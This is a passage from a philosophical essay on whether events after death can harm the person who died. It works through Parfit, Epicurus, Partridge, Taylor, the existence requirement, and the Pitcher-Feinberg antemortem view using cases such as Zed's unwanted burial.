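The Unrestricted Theory counts all of these events, including the stranger's recovery and the avalanche, as good or bad for the person who had the desire. Preference-hedonism counts none of them. Parfit said that on this view, nothing bad can happen to a person once he is dead.

Parfit did not apply objective list theories to the dead, but his sample lists suggest some answers. Slander is on the list of bad things. Suppose it is bad for a living woman to be slandered, even if she never hears of it and it has no effect on her. A list theorist then faces much the same question as the Success Theorist about why the slander should stop being bad for her once she is dead. Deception is also on the list, but it is a less promising example because nobody can give a dead person a new false belief. A friend who makes a deathbed promise without meaning to keep it deceives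 someone who is still alive.

Being a good parent is on Parfit's list of good things, so the failed parent may be worse off even if he never cared about being a good parent. But a list theorist might think he failed when he made his mistakes, whatever became of the children. Their later lives would affect how well his life went only if being a good parent requires good results as well as good parenting.

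Both preference-hedonism and the Success Theory come in two forms. The summative form adds up the fulfilment and frustration of all the relevant desires, as the sums in Zed's case did when they gave his wish for cremation a value of 5 units. Parfit preferred the global form, which counts only people's preferences about their whole lives, or about some part of them considered as a whole. He imagined injecting you with a drug that gives you a very strong desire for another dose every morning, and providing you with a lifetime's supply. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. On the summative form he has done you a favour, because you now fulfil a strong desire every day, although you would rather not be addicted.

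Heathwood doubts that the case is possible as described, because on Parfit's own account of pleasure, an injection you want while you are having it is pleasant. He also finds Parfit's definition of a global preference unclear, since even the hope of becoming a philosopher is not about one's whole life.

If we can make sense of the distinction, it may separate some of the dead from others. The parent's wish to have succeeded with his children, and the campaigner's wish not to have spent fifty years in vain, are plausibly global. Zed's wish is harder to place, because he may have thought of cremation as the right end to the life he had led, or he may just have disliked the idea of a grave.

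Parfit did not choose among these theories. He said early in the book that deciding between them would take at least another book, and in Appendix I he wrote, "I shall not attempt an answer here". He suggested that what is good for people might be a composite, such as having knowledge, engaging in rational activity, experiencing mutual love and being aware of beauty, while strongly wanting just these things. Heathwood suspects that Parfit found this theory the most attractive. Parfit did not say what it would imply about the dead. Everything in his example is something people have or do while they are alive, so later events would matter only if they could affect whether someone had these things, for instance whether a dead scientist's belief had amounted to knowledge.

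### Whether death adds only ignorance

The weakest step in the argument is the fourth premise, that death adds only that the parent will never know. The exile is ignorant of his children's lives, but he exists while they are failing, whereas the dead parent does not. Heathwood treats Parfit's passage as an instance of a more general argument from harm that people never feel to harm after death, and he points out that one can accept the first and still doubt the second. On this objection, the problem is that there is nobody for the failure to be bad for, not that the parent is ignorant of it. Parfit did not discuss this in the appendix.

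Parfit's argument still works against people whose only reason for denying posthumous harm is that the dead never find out. Feinberg thought the law often took this attitude, apparently on the maxim that what a dead man doesn't know can't hurt him. Anyone who relies on that maxim has to explain why events the exile never learns about can harm him.

We can test the objection by making the two cases more alike. Suppose the exile spends his last ten years in a coma from which he will never wake. He exists, but he knows nothing, and nothing his children do will affect his experience. Their lives collapse either in the last week of the coma or in the week after his death. A Success Theorist who counts the first collapse but not the second must think that whether the collapse was bad for him depends on a difference of a few days. It is hard to believe that this difference affects how well he succeeded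 as a parent.

The theorist could reply that neither collapse is bad for him, because a man in a permanent coma no longer wants anything. But that reply depends on his desires being gone, not on the man being gone, so it would apply equally to living people who have stopped caring about something.

Levenbook (2013), in *Welfare and Harm After Death*, defends posthumous harm with an argument she says has the same form as Parfit's. As Heathwood reports it, she begins with a woman who is sexually abused while in a coma. The abuse degrades her, and Levenbook argues that abusing a dead woman's body in the same way degrades the woman who died. The argument does not depend on what either victim wanted, so it could persuade someone who rejects the Success Theory. But like Parfit's, it moves from a victim who exists to one who does not.

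Parfit's wording suggests a further reply. He wrote that the children's troubles show that the exile's desire is unfulfilled, and that the dead parent's life turns out to have been a failure. On this reading, the parent brought up his children while he was alive, and what happens to them later determines whether he did it successfully. Nothing bad happens to him after his death, so he would not need to exist when they fail, just as the lazy technician's victims did not need to exist when he neglected to check the tank. But those victims did exist when the radiation reached them. A critic will ask when anything comparable happened to the parent, and Parfit did not say.

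## The view that nothing after death can harm the person who died

Parfit did not say when anything bad happened to the parent whose children failed after his death. An Epicurean would say that their failure was not bad for him at any time. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, Epicurus gave two reasons not to fear death. The first is that "good and evil imply awareness, and death is the privation of all awareness". The second is that death has not come while we exist, and "when death is come, we are not". Cyr, in *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?*, treats these as separate arguments. Only the first depends on hedonism, so people who reject hedonism still have to answer the second.

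### The argument from awareness

Epicurus left several steps of the argument from awareness unstated. Following the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can fill them in like this:

1. Pleasant experiences are the only things that are intrinsically good for a person, and painful experiences are the only things that are intrinsically bad.
2. Being dead is not an experience, so it is not intrinsically bad for the person who is dead.
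3. Anything else that is bad for people must be bad extrinsically, by causing them to have something intrinsically bad.
4. Being dead causes no experiences.
5. So being dead is not bad for the person at all.

The argument is about being dead, not about dying, which can be very painful. It also applies to Zed's burial, which he did not experience and which caused him no experiences. Zed may have dreaded the grave while he was alive. Epicurus thought that if something will not trouble us when it is present, the pain of expecting it is groundless, so he would presumably have advised Zed to get rid of his dread and not to concern himself with the grave.

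Many philosophers reject step 1, because it seems bad for people when their friends secretly betray them. Others have attacked step 3. As Nagel pointed out, an event can also be bad for people by preventing something good, so death can be bad for them without causing any pain. This is the deprivation account of death, which Nagel, Feldman and Ben Bradley have defended. It explains how Zed could lose 60 units of well-being by dying at sixty, even if he died in his sleep.

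Epicurus said that the wise want the most pleasant time and not merely the longest, just as they choose the more pleasant food and not simply the larger portion. That is a good reason not to want more years regardless of what they are like, but it is no answer to someone whose further years would have been pleasant.

However, the deprivation account does not show that the burial was bad for Zed, because it corrects step 3 but leaves step 1 unchanged. A hedonist can accept the correction and still say that the burial deprived Zed of nothing, because all his pleasures and pains had already ended.

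The hedonist's claim about the burial depends on death being permanent, which both sides take for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary machine, the Corpse Reanimator, that returns a dead body's molecules to where they were before death and restarts its vital activities. If the machine existed and Zed's relatives burned his body before anyone could use it, they might well deprive him of many good years, because he could have had more experiences after he died.

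*Posthumous harms* (2008), a chapter of *Annihilation*, a book on the significance of death, notes with surprise that many philosophers think death can harm the person who dies if and only if later events can. A hedonistic deprivation account implies that death can harm that person but later events cannot. Bradley seems to hold such a view, since he defends the deprivation account and Heathwood lists him among those who think that an event can be good or bad for people only if it affects their experience. Nagel, by contrast, thought that breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead man. The deprivation account alone would not have supported that conclusion, so he also had to deny that all evils are experiences, and he held that much of a man's life takes place outside its boundaries.

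### Partridge on interests without an owner

The no-harm view does not rest only on hedonism, so even people who think that failure or deceit can be bad in itself can't ignore it. In 1981 the American philosopher Ernest Partridge defended it on the ground that the person no longer exists after death. He was arguing against Feinberg, who held that to harm people is to invade their interests, and that people have an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. Feinberg thought that some interests, such as an interest in one's reputation or in the success of a cause, outlive the people who have them. He pointed out that a want is fulfilled when the thing wanted comes about, whether or not anyone feels satisfied.

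Partridge agreed that people want things to happen, and not merely to feel content. But he thought an outcome is in somebody's interest only if it matters to somebody, and after Zed's death there is nobody to whom his cremation would matter in this way. His relatives may care about it, but that gives only them an interest in it. Partridge also argued against Feinberg from Feinberg's own principle that a being without awareness, desires or purposes has no interests.

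Feinberg also argued that our lives consist partly of relations to people and projects far away from us. Partridge accepted this too, and he allowed that some of these relations survive death. Someone who founded a museum, for example, is still the benefactor of its visitors after she dies. But he thought that interests do not survive, because having an interest involves standing to gain or lose, and only someone whom events can still affect can gain or lose. He wrote that "after death no events can alter a moment of a person's life" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Future people do not exist now either, but we can affect the lives they will have, as the lazy technician did when he failed to check the tank.

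This argument is persuasive against the idea that an interest can outlast its owner, but less so against the claim that Zed, while alive, already had a stake in what his relatives would do later. Partridge would answer that nobody can alter a completed life. But someone who thinks Zed had such a stake may think the burial settles whether he got what he wanted without altering anything in his life.

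Partridge also responded to the comparison between the dead and people who never find out, which is the basis of Parfit's argument about the exile. Feinberg had asked why, if a libel harms a living man who never learns of it or feels its effects, it shouldn't also harm him when he is dead. Partridge could find no relevant difference between the two cases, and he concluded, somewhat reluctantly, that the libel harms neither man.

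He tried to explain why this is so hard to believe. We find it difficult to imagine a libel that has no effects, because we keep expecting a cold stare or a rejected job application. As readers we also know about the libel, and we easily slip from our own point of view into the victim's. And we may fear that if the libel did no harm, it was not wrong. Partridge thought this fear was misplaced, since he believed we can wrong the dead without harming them.

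Parfit and Partridge therefore agreed that the dead can be harmed if, and only if, the living can be harmed without feeling it. Parfit argued that since the exile can be harmed in this way, so can the dead parent. Partridge was so sure that nothing can harm the dead that he denied unfelt harm to the living. Both arguments are valid. But Partridge's position implies that the living exile loses nothing when his children fail because of him, and most people who are not already hedonists will find that harder to accept than Partridge's claim about the dead.

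Heathwood names Joan Callahan, writing in 1987, and Walter Ott as others who have relied on the missing subject. Callahan also thought that harm must affect a person's experience, so she could have reached her conclusion from either claim. In *Are There Duties To The Dead?*, Ott describes a Mrs White, who spent much of her working life on a small laundromat and left it to her son Jimmy. Jimmy wonders whether selling it would harm her, or whether he has a duty to keep it going. Ott argues that he has no such duty to her, because she no longer exists and there is no good answer to the question of whom he would owe it to.

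### Harm as a change in the person

Mark Bernstein and Walter Glannon defended a principle that is broader than hedonism but also implies that nothing after death can harm the person who died. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, something is intrinsically good or bad for people only if it reduces to their intrinsic, non-relational properties, which they have because of what they themselves are like and not because of how they relate to anything else. Being in pain is such a property, but being an uncle is not, since a man can become an uncle when his sister gives birth on the other side of the world, without changing in himself.

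Hedonism is only one version of this principle. When Freud preferred to think clearly in torment, his clarity of mind was a feature of Freud himself, so Bernstein and Glannon could accept that it was good for him even though he was in pain. They would have to deny that the burial was bad for Zed. It left his last wish unfulfilled, but that is a fact about his relation to a later event, much like the fact that Confucius lived on a planet where Parfit would one day cut his cheek.

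Some of the principle's appeal comes from the way we ordinarily judge how people are doing. If a friend had asked how Zed was doing at fifty, it would have been odd to reply that the answer depended on what would happen at his funeral. Arguing against people who explain posthumous harm by frustrated desires, David Velleman wrote that we ordinarily regard how well someone is doing now as "a fact intrinsic to the present". But he also thought that later events can change the meaning of earlier ones, and so affect the value of the person's life. His remark therefore only partly supports Bernstein and Glannon. Perhaps nothing later can affect how well Zed was doing on a particular day, although later events can affect how well his life went as a whole.

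The principle also has consequences for the living. Suppose one woman's husband loves her, and another's only pretends to, so skilfully that it never makes any difference to her. The two women could have all the same non-relational properties, in which case the principle implies that neither is better off than the other. The same problem arises for knowledge, because whether someone knows something depends partly on whether it is true. Anyone who thinks that love and knowledge are good for people in themselves will probably reject the principle, regardless of what it implies about the dead.

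### Taylor's Epicureanism

James Stacey Taylor gives the fullest recent defence of the no-harm view in *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (2012). He begins with John Wyclif, a critic of the Catholic Church who died in 1384. In 1428 the Church dug up his remains and burned them to punish him, but Taylor thinks the punishment failed. He argues that death does not harm the person who dies, that nothing after death can do so either, and that we cannot wrong the dead. On this last point he goes further than Partridge.

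Taylor is a hedonist about well-being, so it follows almost at once that posthumous harm is impossible. He spends much of his effort explaining why so many people believe in it. He thinks that if we can explain their intuitions without supposing that later events affect the dead, we should prefer that explanation because it is simpler. According to Olick (2013), in a review of *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*, he explains these intuitions by distinguishing harm to a person from harm for a person. Harm to a person makes their experience worse and so lowers their well-being, whereas harm for a person thwarts one of their interests, which may have nothing to do with how well off they are.

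Olick gives the example of a father who works hard to save for his children's education, and whose savings disappear in a recession after his death. Taylor could call this a harm for the father but not to him. That seems reasonable if the father was saving purely for his children's sake. It is less convincing for the woman who spent fifty years trying to save Venice. She wanted the city to survive, but she also wanted not to have wasted her life, and that wish was about how her own life went. Taylor would have to say she was wrong about what her well-being consisted of. Olick suspects that harm to a person and harm for a person may not really differ. He also thinks that Taylor should bear more of the burden of proof because she is challenging an established view.

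*Mortal Harm and the Antemortem Experience of Death* (2014), a response in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, suggests that Taylor's main argument against the harm of death begs the question. A believer in posthumous harm could object to his hedonism in much the same way. If the campaigner's failure was bad for her, then well-being depends on more than pleasure and pain, so Taylor cannot assume hedonism in order to show that her failure was not bad for her.

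A newer argument for the no-harm view does not start from hedonism or from the absence of the person. Kultgen (2022), in *Posthumous Repugnancy*, considers a life that was exceptionally good every day until the end. If posthumous harm is possible, a great many minor harms after death could make that life not worth living. Suppose that everything else in Zed's life is worth 600 units, and that each frustrated wish about the time after his death lowers that total by 5. Then 121 such wishes would bring it below zero. A smaller loss per wish would raise the number needed, but with any fixed loss, enough frustrated wishes would still bring the total below zero.

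### The existence requirement

*Death does not harm the one who dies*, a recent defence of Epicurus's argument from our absence, calls the argument's premises undeniable if death is the final end of our conscious existence. But it also mentions the suspicion that Epicurus equivocates on the word "nothing" when he concludes that death is nothing to us. He might mean only that we are never in the condition of being dead, which follows from the premises. If he means that nothing about being dead is bad for us, he needs a further premise.

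Levenbook similarly argues in *Welfare and Harm After Death* that posthumous harm isn't ruled out just because an event harms people only if it lowers their welfare and nobody exists after death. To rule it out, we must add what she calls Mortality-Bounded Welfare, the thesis that no event after the end of people's lives can detrimentally affect their welfare. But this is very close to what the two sides disagree about, so anyone who denies posthumous harm needs an independent reason to accept it.

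The usual reason for this view is the existence requirement. In McMahan's version, people can be the subject of a misfortune only if they exist when it occurs. The requirement still allows the cause of a misfortune to come before the person exists. In one of Heathwood's examples, a company dumps toxic waste near the house where a boy called Jules will be born two years later. Suppose Jules would have been born there anyway, and the waste makes him ill when he is six. The company harmed him, although he did not exist when it dumped the waste.

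So the requirement cannot be that people must exist when the cause of their harm occurs. Jules only has to exist during the illness. Heathwood therefore restricts the requirement to what is intrinsically bad. Something can be intrinsically bad for a person at a time only if the person exists at that time. The dumping was not bad for Jules in itself, so it is not a counterexample.

With this restriction, the requirement directly rules out only that the burial was intrinsically bad for Zed when it happened. The burial could still have been bad for him because of its effects, as the dumping was for Jules. But Jules had not yet been born when the waste was dumped, so it could make him ill later. Zed had no future for the burial to affect, so any effects that made it bad for him would have to be in his past.

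Martha Nussbaum once gave a stricter version of the requirement. Cyr quotes her as saying that an event can be good or bad for people only if, when it is present, they exist as subjects "of at least possible experience". If Feldman is right that people usually persist for a while as corpses, Zed may still have existed when his relatives buried him, but on Nussbaum's version the burial could not have been bad for him, because he was no longer capable of experience. Her version may also handle the case of the exile who spends his last ten years in a coma from which he will never wake. She would not need to claim that a few days' difference matters, because he was probably not a subject of possible experience even before he died. But then she would also have to say that abusing a woman in a permanent coma is not bad for that woman.

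Nagel used a case to show that a person can suffer a misfortune without being able to appreciate it. An intelligent adult suffers a brain injury that reduces him to the mental condition of a contented infant. He does not mind, and Nagel doubted whether he still exists, but most people would pity him. Nussbaum replied that the injured man is very plausibly the same person, and that this is part of why we think he has suffered a loss. If so, we can learn little about the dead from this case.

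In later work, Nussbaum partly conceded that events after death can matter to the person who died. Virgil is said to have asked for the *Aeneid* to be burned at his death. If his friends had burned it, his importance for later literature would have been completely different, and Nussbaum thought it not implausible that such events alter the significance of his life of striving. Cyr expects a convinced Epicurean to be unmoved by this, since Virgil was no longer there to be affected, and doubts that examples of this kind will persuade either side.

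### The dilemma

The existence requirement limits where a believer in posthumous harm can put the harm. Heathwood presents the difficulty as a dilemma:

1. If posthumous harm is possible, then it befalls the person either after death or before it.
2. It does not befall the person after death, because that would violate the existence requirement.
3. It does not befall the person before death, because that would require backward causation.
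4. So posthumous harm is impossible.

Suppose Zed wants to be cremated, but he dies on Monday and his relatives bury him on Friday. If the harm occurs on Friday, Zed no longer exists to be harmed. If it occurs on Sunday, while he is still alive, then something his relatives do on Friday seems to affect him five days earlier. Raymond Belliotti describes believers in posthumous harm as caught between "free-floating, detached interests" and "retroactive attribution".

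The first premise assumes that every harm occurs at some time. Some philosophers deny this, and say that the burial was bad for Zed but not at any particular time. The premise may also be a problem for people who use the dilemma but think that death itself is bad. If it means that every harm makes its victim worse off at some particular time, it casts doubt on the deprivation account too, because it is not obvious when Zed was worse off for having died.

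But a deprivation theorist can take the premise to be about when the intrinsic good or bad would occur. Zed's death was bad for him, even if it added nothing bad to his life, because he would otherwise have been alive to enjoy ten more good years. The burial took no years from him, so if it was bad for him, it must have added something bad to the sixty years he had already lived, or kept something good out of them. So the dilemma can still count against posthumous harm without implying that death is harmless.

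The second premise depends on the existence requirement and the termination thesis, and some philosophers have given up one or the other. The third premise assumes that the burial could have made a difference to the living Zed only by causing something to happen to him. George Pitcher denied this in 1984. In his example, if the world ended during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, that would make Reagan's presidency the penultimate one without having to cause anything to happen to Reagan in the past.

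Taylor replies that being harmed, unlike being penultimate, is not just a position in a sequence. To harm Zed, the burial would have to make his well-being lower than it was before, or lower than it would have been if his relatives had cremated him. Pitcher's example does not show that a later event can do that. But a desire theorist can accept Taylor's definition and say that Zed's well-being was lower than it would have been, because his wish was not fulfilled. Taylor can reject this only because he thinks wishes do not affect well-being unless they affect experience.

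## The view that the harm falls on the person while alive

Pitcher's example about Reagan comes from his 1984 paper "The Misfortunes of the Dead", in which he explained who suffers posthumous harm and when. Feinberg drew heavily on the paper, before it was in print, for his own account in *Harm to Others* (1984). Both held that the burial harms Zed as he was while alive. This is the antemortem view, which Heathwood calls the standard answer to the objection that a dead person is no longer there to be harmed. In the 1970s Feinberg had said that the harm falls on the interests people leave behind, but he gave that up.

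### The living person and the dead one

Pitcher noticed that we can describe a dead man as he was at some time in his life or as he is now, "mouldering, perhaps, in a grave" (quoted in *How to conceive the dignity of the dead?*). He called the first the ante-mortem person and the second the post-mortem person. "Zed disliked graves" describes the ante-mortem Zed, while "Zed is two metres underground" describes the post-mortem Zed. Only the ante-mortem Zed can be harmed.

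Pitcher applied the distinction to wrongs before harms. If Zed's relatives promised to cremate him and then broke the promise, they wronged the man who was alive when they made it. Pitcher extended this to harm by adding that an event harms people when it goes against their more important desires or interests, whether or not they know about it.

Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, describes the case Pitcher used to bring these ideas together. The philosopher George Berkeley had a son, William, who died at fourteen. Suppose William had a genetic condition that made an early death inevitable. Berkeley would have been miserable had he known, but Pitcher thought the harm to him was having a son who was going to die young, whether or not he ever found out. If Berkeley had died first, he would still have had such a son while he was alive. Pitcher concluded that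 the shadow of a harmful event can "reach back across the chasm even of a person's death".

The genetic condition makes this conclusion easier to accept than it should be. William already has the condition during his father's lifetime, so a reader may think that what is bad for Berkeley is a fact about his son's present health. Suppose instead that William is healthy and that lightning kills him a year after his father's death. Nothing in Berkeley's lifetime dooms the boy, so it is less obvious that Berkeley suffered any misfortune. Pitcher's view has to cover this case as well as Zed's burial, which is more like the lightning case because nothing need have been wrong with his relatives' intentions on the day he died.

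### How a later event can settle an earlier truth

Suppose again that Zed dies on Monday and his relatives bury him on Friday. The antemortem view explains how this harms him in four steps:

1. On Sunday, Zed wants his relatives to cremate him after his death.
2. The burial on Friday makes it true that the desire he had on Sunday is a frustrated one.
3. If someone has a frustrated desire at a certain time, that person is worse off at that time because of it.
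4. So Zed was worse off on Sunday than he would have been if his relatives had later cremated him.

Heathwood uses the case of a smoker called Mia to argue that the second step doesn't involve backward causation, though it may look as if it does. Mia lights a cigarette and announces that it is the last she will smoke. Five years later she smokes another. This makes her announcement false, but it doesn't change the earlier cigarette, which burned just as it would have if she had never smoked again. In the same way, the burial determines whether Zed's desire about the future was one that events would fulfil.

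Pitcher made a similar point about distance. He thought that if a man's son dies abroad, the death harms the father at once, although no signal could have reached him yet. The father had a strong interest in his son's being alive, and the death makes it true of him that his son is dead. We don't suppose that the death must also send some instantaneous influence across the sea. Pitcher thought we also needn't suppose that, if the son died after the father, the death would have to send an influence back in time to harm him.

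According to Feinberg, the harm begins when the person acquires the interest that a later event will defeat. Suppose Zed decided on cremation at fifty and died at sixty. In the earlier sums, he was 10 units worse off if his relatives buried him instead of cremating him. If we spread that loss evenly over the ten years in which he had the desire, each year was one unit worse than it would have been. No part of the loss falls on Friday, so the account meets the existence requirement.

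### Luper's version

Luper calls the antemortem view "priorism" in *Mortal Harm* and applies it to death as well as to events after it. He argues that a creature can incur harm at a time only if its well-being can rise or fall at that time. A shoe isn't worse off for having no friends, because nothing could make it better or worse off, and the same is true of the dead. But a living person's well-being can rise or fall, and Luper thinks facts about the future can be against the interests that person has now.

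Luper's main example is a man who has made a project a central focus of his life. The man dies when it is almost complete, and his daughter would have finished it if his son had not destroyed it. Luper says that the son's act harmed the father during the time when he had an interest in the project's success. Like Parfit's example of Venice, this is easier to accept than Zed's case, because the father put so much of his life into the work.

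Luper offers two assumptions, either of which would allow future events to matter in this way. The first is that throughout our lives, it is in our interest that our lives as a whole go as well as possible. The second, which he finds especially plausible, is that later events can advance or impede at least some of the interests we have now. The choice between them affects when the harm falls. If the campaigner took up the cause of Venice at thirty, the first assumption seems to imply that the later flood was already bad for her when she was five. If we rely only on the interests she had at particular times, the flood was bad for her from the age of thirty.

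Luper (2012), in *Retroactive Harms and Wrongs*, calls a harm retroactive if the person incurs it before the event responsible for it. He accepts that no event causally affects anything earlier, but he denies that a later event would need backward causation to be responsible for a harm incurred during life. He claims only that some events after death harm some people. A man who did not care about his reputation or remains, and who left no unfinished work, might have had no interests that later events could defeat.

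### Whether harming can work in this way

Taylor accepts that cases like Mia's are innocent, but he wants a separate argument about harm, as with Reagan's presidency. Heathwood thinks defenders of the antemortem view can supply one. Everyone should agree that the burial makes Zed's earlier desire a frustrated one. The next step just applies the principle that having a frustrated desire makes a person worse off, and this doesn't require the burial to have any further influence on Sunday.

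This seems right, but it helps only people who accept the principle. Glannon rejects it. He agrees that a later event can logically entail that someone's interests were going to fail, but he does not count this as harm because it changes nothing in the person. Christopher Belshaw similarly connects harm with a person's internal condition. He imagines a writer who spends years on a book that fails completely after her death. Her experience would have been the same if the book had done very well.

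Scarre (2013), in *The vulnerability of the dead*, defends Pitcher and Feinberg against both critics. He thinks people often reject the view because they misunderstand it. Critics keep repeating that nobody can suffer harm without existing, and Pitcher and Feinberg agree. On their account, the harm falls on the living person even though the harmful event comes after death, so Scarre finds it potentially misleading to call this a theory of posthumous harm. He also thinks Belshaw's example assumes what it should prove. The writer's experience is the same whether the book succeeds or fails, but this doesn't show that she loses nothing unless well-being depends entirely on experience.

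Joan Callahan raised a different difficulty. Suppose Zed decides on cremation, but a mortician's negligence leads to his being buried. If the harm occurred while Zed was alive, she argued, then the mortician would be to blame at that time, before doing anything wrong. He might even have been a schoolboy when Zed made the decision. Raymond Belliotti replied that defenders of the view can date the harm to Zed's lifetime and still say that nobody is to blame until the mortician acts. Other cases support his claim that blame and harm can occur at different times. The company that dumped toxic waste two years before Jules's birth was to blame eight years before he fell ill. If blame can come long before a harm, we need a reason to think it can never come after one.

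### When the person is worse off

Dating the harm is a more serious problem. All desire theories face it because, as *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* points out, people often want something at one time that comes about only when they no longer want it. The antemortem view dates the benefit or harm to the time of the desire, which Heathwood considers a weaker point in the view than its supposed backward causation.

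Velleman's view that how well people are doing now does not depend on their future counts against this dating. The antemortem view implies that Zed, healthy and contented at fifty-five, was already slightly worse off because of the burial. A defender could reply that when we ask how people are doing, we usually mean their health, mood and circumstances, and that other things may also be good or bad for them. If a woman's husband only pretends to love her, we might say that she is doing well and still pity her. But she is already being deceived, whereas Zed's burial had not yet happened.

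To make retroactive harm seem less strange, Luper imagines a driver who accidentally cuts off a vengeful man called Spiteman. Next month, Spiteman will convince the driver's fiancée that the driver is a notorious criminal. In two months she will marry the driver anyway, loathing him but pretending to love him. The driver now has an interest in having her love in two months' time, so Luper concludes that he is already worse off. Someone who agrees with Velleman can reply that the driver is fine today and will be badly off after the wedding. The same reply works whenever the victim will still be alive at the later time, so such examples don't force us to say that the harm occurs before then.

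In another of Luper's cases, a colleague visits a man on his deathbed and tells him she has stolen his manuscript and will destroy it a week after he dies. Luper says that the man is now aware of a blow to his present interests. That description is natural, but the man would be just as distressed if she were lying. We can separate the destruction from the distress by supposing that she says nothing. We then have to decide whether he is worse off on his deathbed because she will later destroy the manuscript, which is the question the example was supposed to help answer.

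Waluchow (1986), in *Feinberg's Theory of “Preposthumous” Harm*, asks why a harm should come before its cause only when the cause occurs after death. Suppose an avalanche kills the exile's child while the exile is still alive. If his interest in the child's welfare fixes the time of the harm, the avalanche harmed him from the day he acquired that interest, perhaps thirty years before it happened. Feinberg could avoid this by limiting his account to events after death, but Waluchow doubts he could give a plausible reason for treating the living differently. Pitcher's own examples support both timings. He said that a son's death harms the father as soon as it occurs, but also that Berkeley suffered the misfortune of having a doomed son long before the boy died.

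Luper accepts the early dating for the living as well, which is at least consistent. It is less odd than it sounds, because most misfortunes are bad in more than one way. Even on the antemortem view, a man who breaks his leg on Friday is in pain only from Friday onwards. The view implies only that, on Monday, his desire to stay uninjured was already one that events would frustrate.

Luper himself has noticed that the antemortem view fits poorly with ordinary thought. Heathwood quotes his remark that people typically do not think they have what they want until the event that fulfils their desire occurs. Suppose that on Thursday a woman wants her team to win on Saturday. Even if the team is going to win, she does not yet have what she wants, and it would be strange to tell her on Sunday that the result had made her better off since Thursday. The view seems more natural for failures, since after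 a defeat we readily say that her hopes had been in vain all week. But this may only be a way of saying how things turned out, and it doesn't follow that she was worse off while she was hoping.

The view also needs a desire, or some similar attitude, to fix when the harm occurs. Suppose that slander is bad for people whether or not they care about it, and that someone slanders a dead woman who never thought about her reputation. Heathwood points out that we then have no obvious way to say when in her life the harm occurred. Kant apparently saw no difficulty here, and wrote that someone who repeats a falsehood about him in a hundred years' time "injures me right now". Scarre thinks Kant probably meant that the slander was a harm at every time, including before his birth and after his death, in which case Kant did not hold the antemortem view.

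### Whether the future is settled

Feinberg explicitly said, and Pitcher seems to have thought, that it was true all along that the person was harmed, although nobody could have known it until later. On this version, the burial on Friday shows that Zed was already worse off on Sunday. This avoids the idea that the relatives changed the past, but it assumes that claims about what people will freely do are already true or false when we make them.

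Hauskeller rejects that assumption. In 2017, he updated Pitcher's example to suppose that Donald Trump might turn out to be the last American president, making Barack Obama the penultimate one. Hauskeller denied that Obama could already be the penultimate president. If he were, Hauskeller argued, no one could succeed Trump, and everything that is going to happen would happen necessarily. He concluded that an event after a person's death could harm them while they were alive only by backward causation.

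The usual answer is that a claim about the future can be true without being necessarily true. If Mia is going to smoke again in five years, it is true today that she will, but it doesn't follow that she has to. She could still refuse the cigarette, and if she were going to refuse it, the claim would be false today. Hauskeller's argument seems to move from what will happen to what must happen, and someone who believes in an open future needs a better argument.

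Someone who accepts another argument for an open future can still hold a version of the antemortem view. Heathwood describes an alternative on which it was not yet true on Sunday that Zed's desire was frustrated, and it becomes true only on Friday, when his relatives bury him. Heathwood concedes that this alternative may have serious problems but denies that backward causation is one of them. One problem is that the account of how Zed was doing on Sunday would seem to change on Friday, which the "true all along" version was meant to avoid.

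The choice between these versions affects another of Hauskeller's objections. He imagines that he has written a philosophical masterpiece and dies expecting it to make him famous. Someone then destroys the book, so his life turns out badly. Two hundred years later a hidden copy is found and he becomes famous, so his life was good after all, until a thousand years later everyone has forgotten him. Hauskeller finds it absurd that a life should keep improving and deteriorating like this. If the relevant facts were true all along, his life stays as good or bad as it was, and only people's opinion of it changes. Whether it was good in this respect depends on what he wanted. If he wanted people to read the book eventually, he got his wish, but if he wanted them never to forget him, he did not. If the future is open, it is harder to avoid saying that the truth about his life keeps changing. Both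 versions allow an event in the very distant future to matter to him, if he had desires about it.

### Priam and Vin Gough

Scarre's main case for the view starts from Aristotle's example of Priam, the king of Troy, who prospered for most of his life and then saw the Greeks destroy his family and city. Scarre imagines that Priam dies while the Greek fleet is still at sea and nobody in Troy suspects an attack. Priam escapes terrible grief, but Scarre thinks it would be strange to conclude that everything had gone well for him, because his achievement only seemed solid and lasting. Scarre adds that this death is worse for Priam in one respect, because he dies deluded.

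Scarre then describes a case that seems to count against the view. Vin Gough, a painter, longs for the critics' approval but gets only their scorn. He dies poor and miserable, convinced that he has failed. A few years later, critics recognise his pictures as masterpieces. According to Pitcher and Feinberg, this should have made his life better, since he had been succeeding at what he set out to do. But Scarre admits that it sounds strained to say the despairing painter was better off than he knew. If we trust that reaction, perhaps we should doubt our reaction to Priam.

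Scarre thinks we can keep both reactions, because well-being includes both how a life feels and whether a person's aims and efforts come to anything. In Priam's case we focus on the destruction of what he built, and in Vin Gough's on his decades of disappointment. Our judgments change when Scarre changes the details. If Priam had cared only about enjoying himself until he died, the fall of Troy would not have been bad for him. If Vin Gough had been confident of his talent and had painted for posterity, posterity's admiration would plausibly have been good for him.

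This explains why the original painter's later fame seems to do so little for him, but it doesn't show that the fame did him any good. His misery could be hiding a small benefit, or there could be no benefit at all. A hedonist could add that Priam's case misleads us too, since we know about the fleet and find it hard to imagine his contentment without pitying him. Scarre's explanation is most useful to people who already think that well-being includes some success as well as good experiences. They can then say that the painter's success was good for him without having to say that he had a good life.

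Scarre also applies the antemortem view to relationships. Suppose Jane's rival spreads lies about her after her death, and the people who loved her come to despise her. In itself this is only a Cambridge change in Jane. But she wanted them to think well of her indefinitely, so the slander makes that wish a failing one during her life. Scarre goes further and argues that love and respect partly consist in a hope that they will continue, so if they collapse after a person's death, the relationship the person had in life is damaged too. Many readers will share Jane's wish but doubt this last step, since a friendship can have been entirely genuine for forty years even if somebody later spoils the survivor's memory of it.

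### Later events and the value of a life

We can also hold that later events affect how good a person's life was without making the person worse off at any earlier moment. Velleman's 1991 proposal about the meaning of earlier events is one such view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dorothy Grover similarly suggested in 1989 that events after death may affect the quality of a person's life, for example by changing the value of what the person accomplished.

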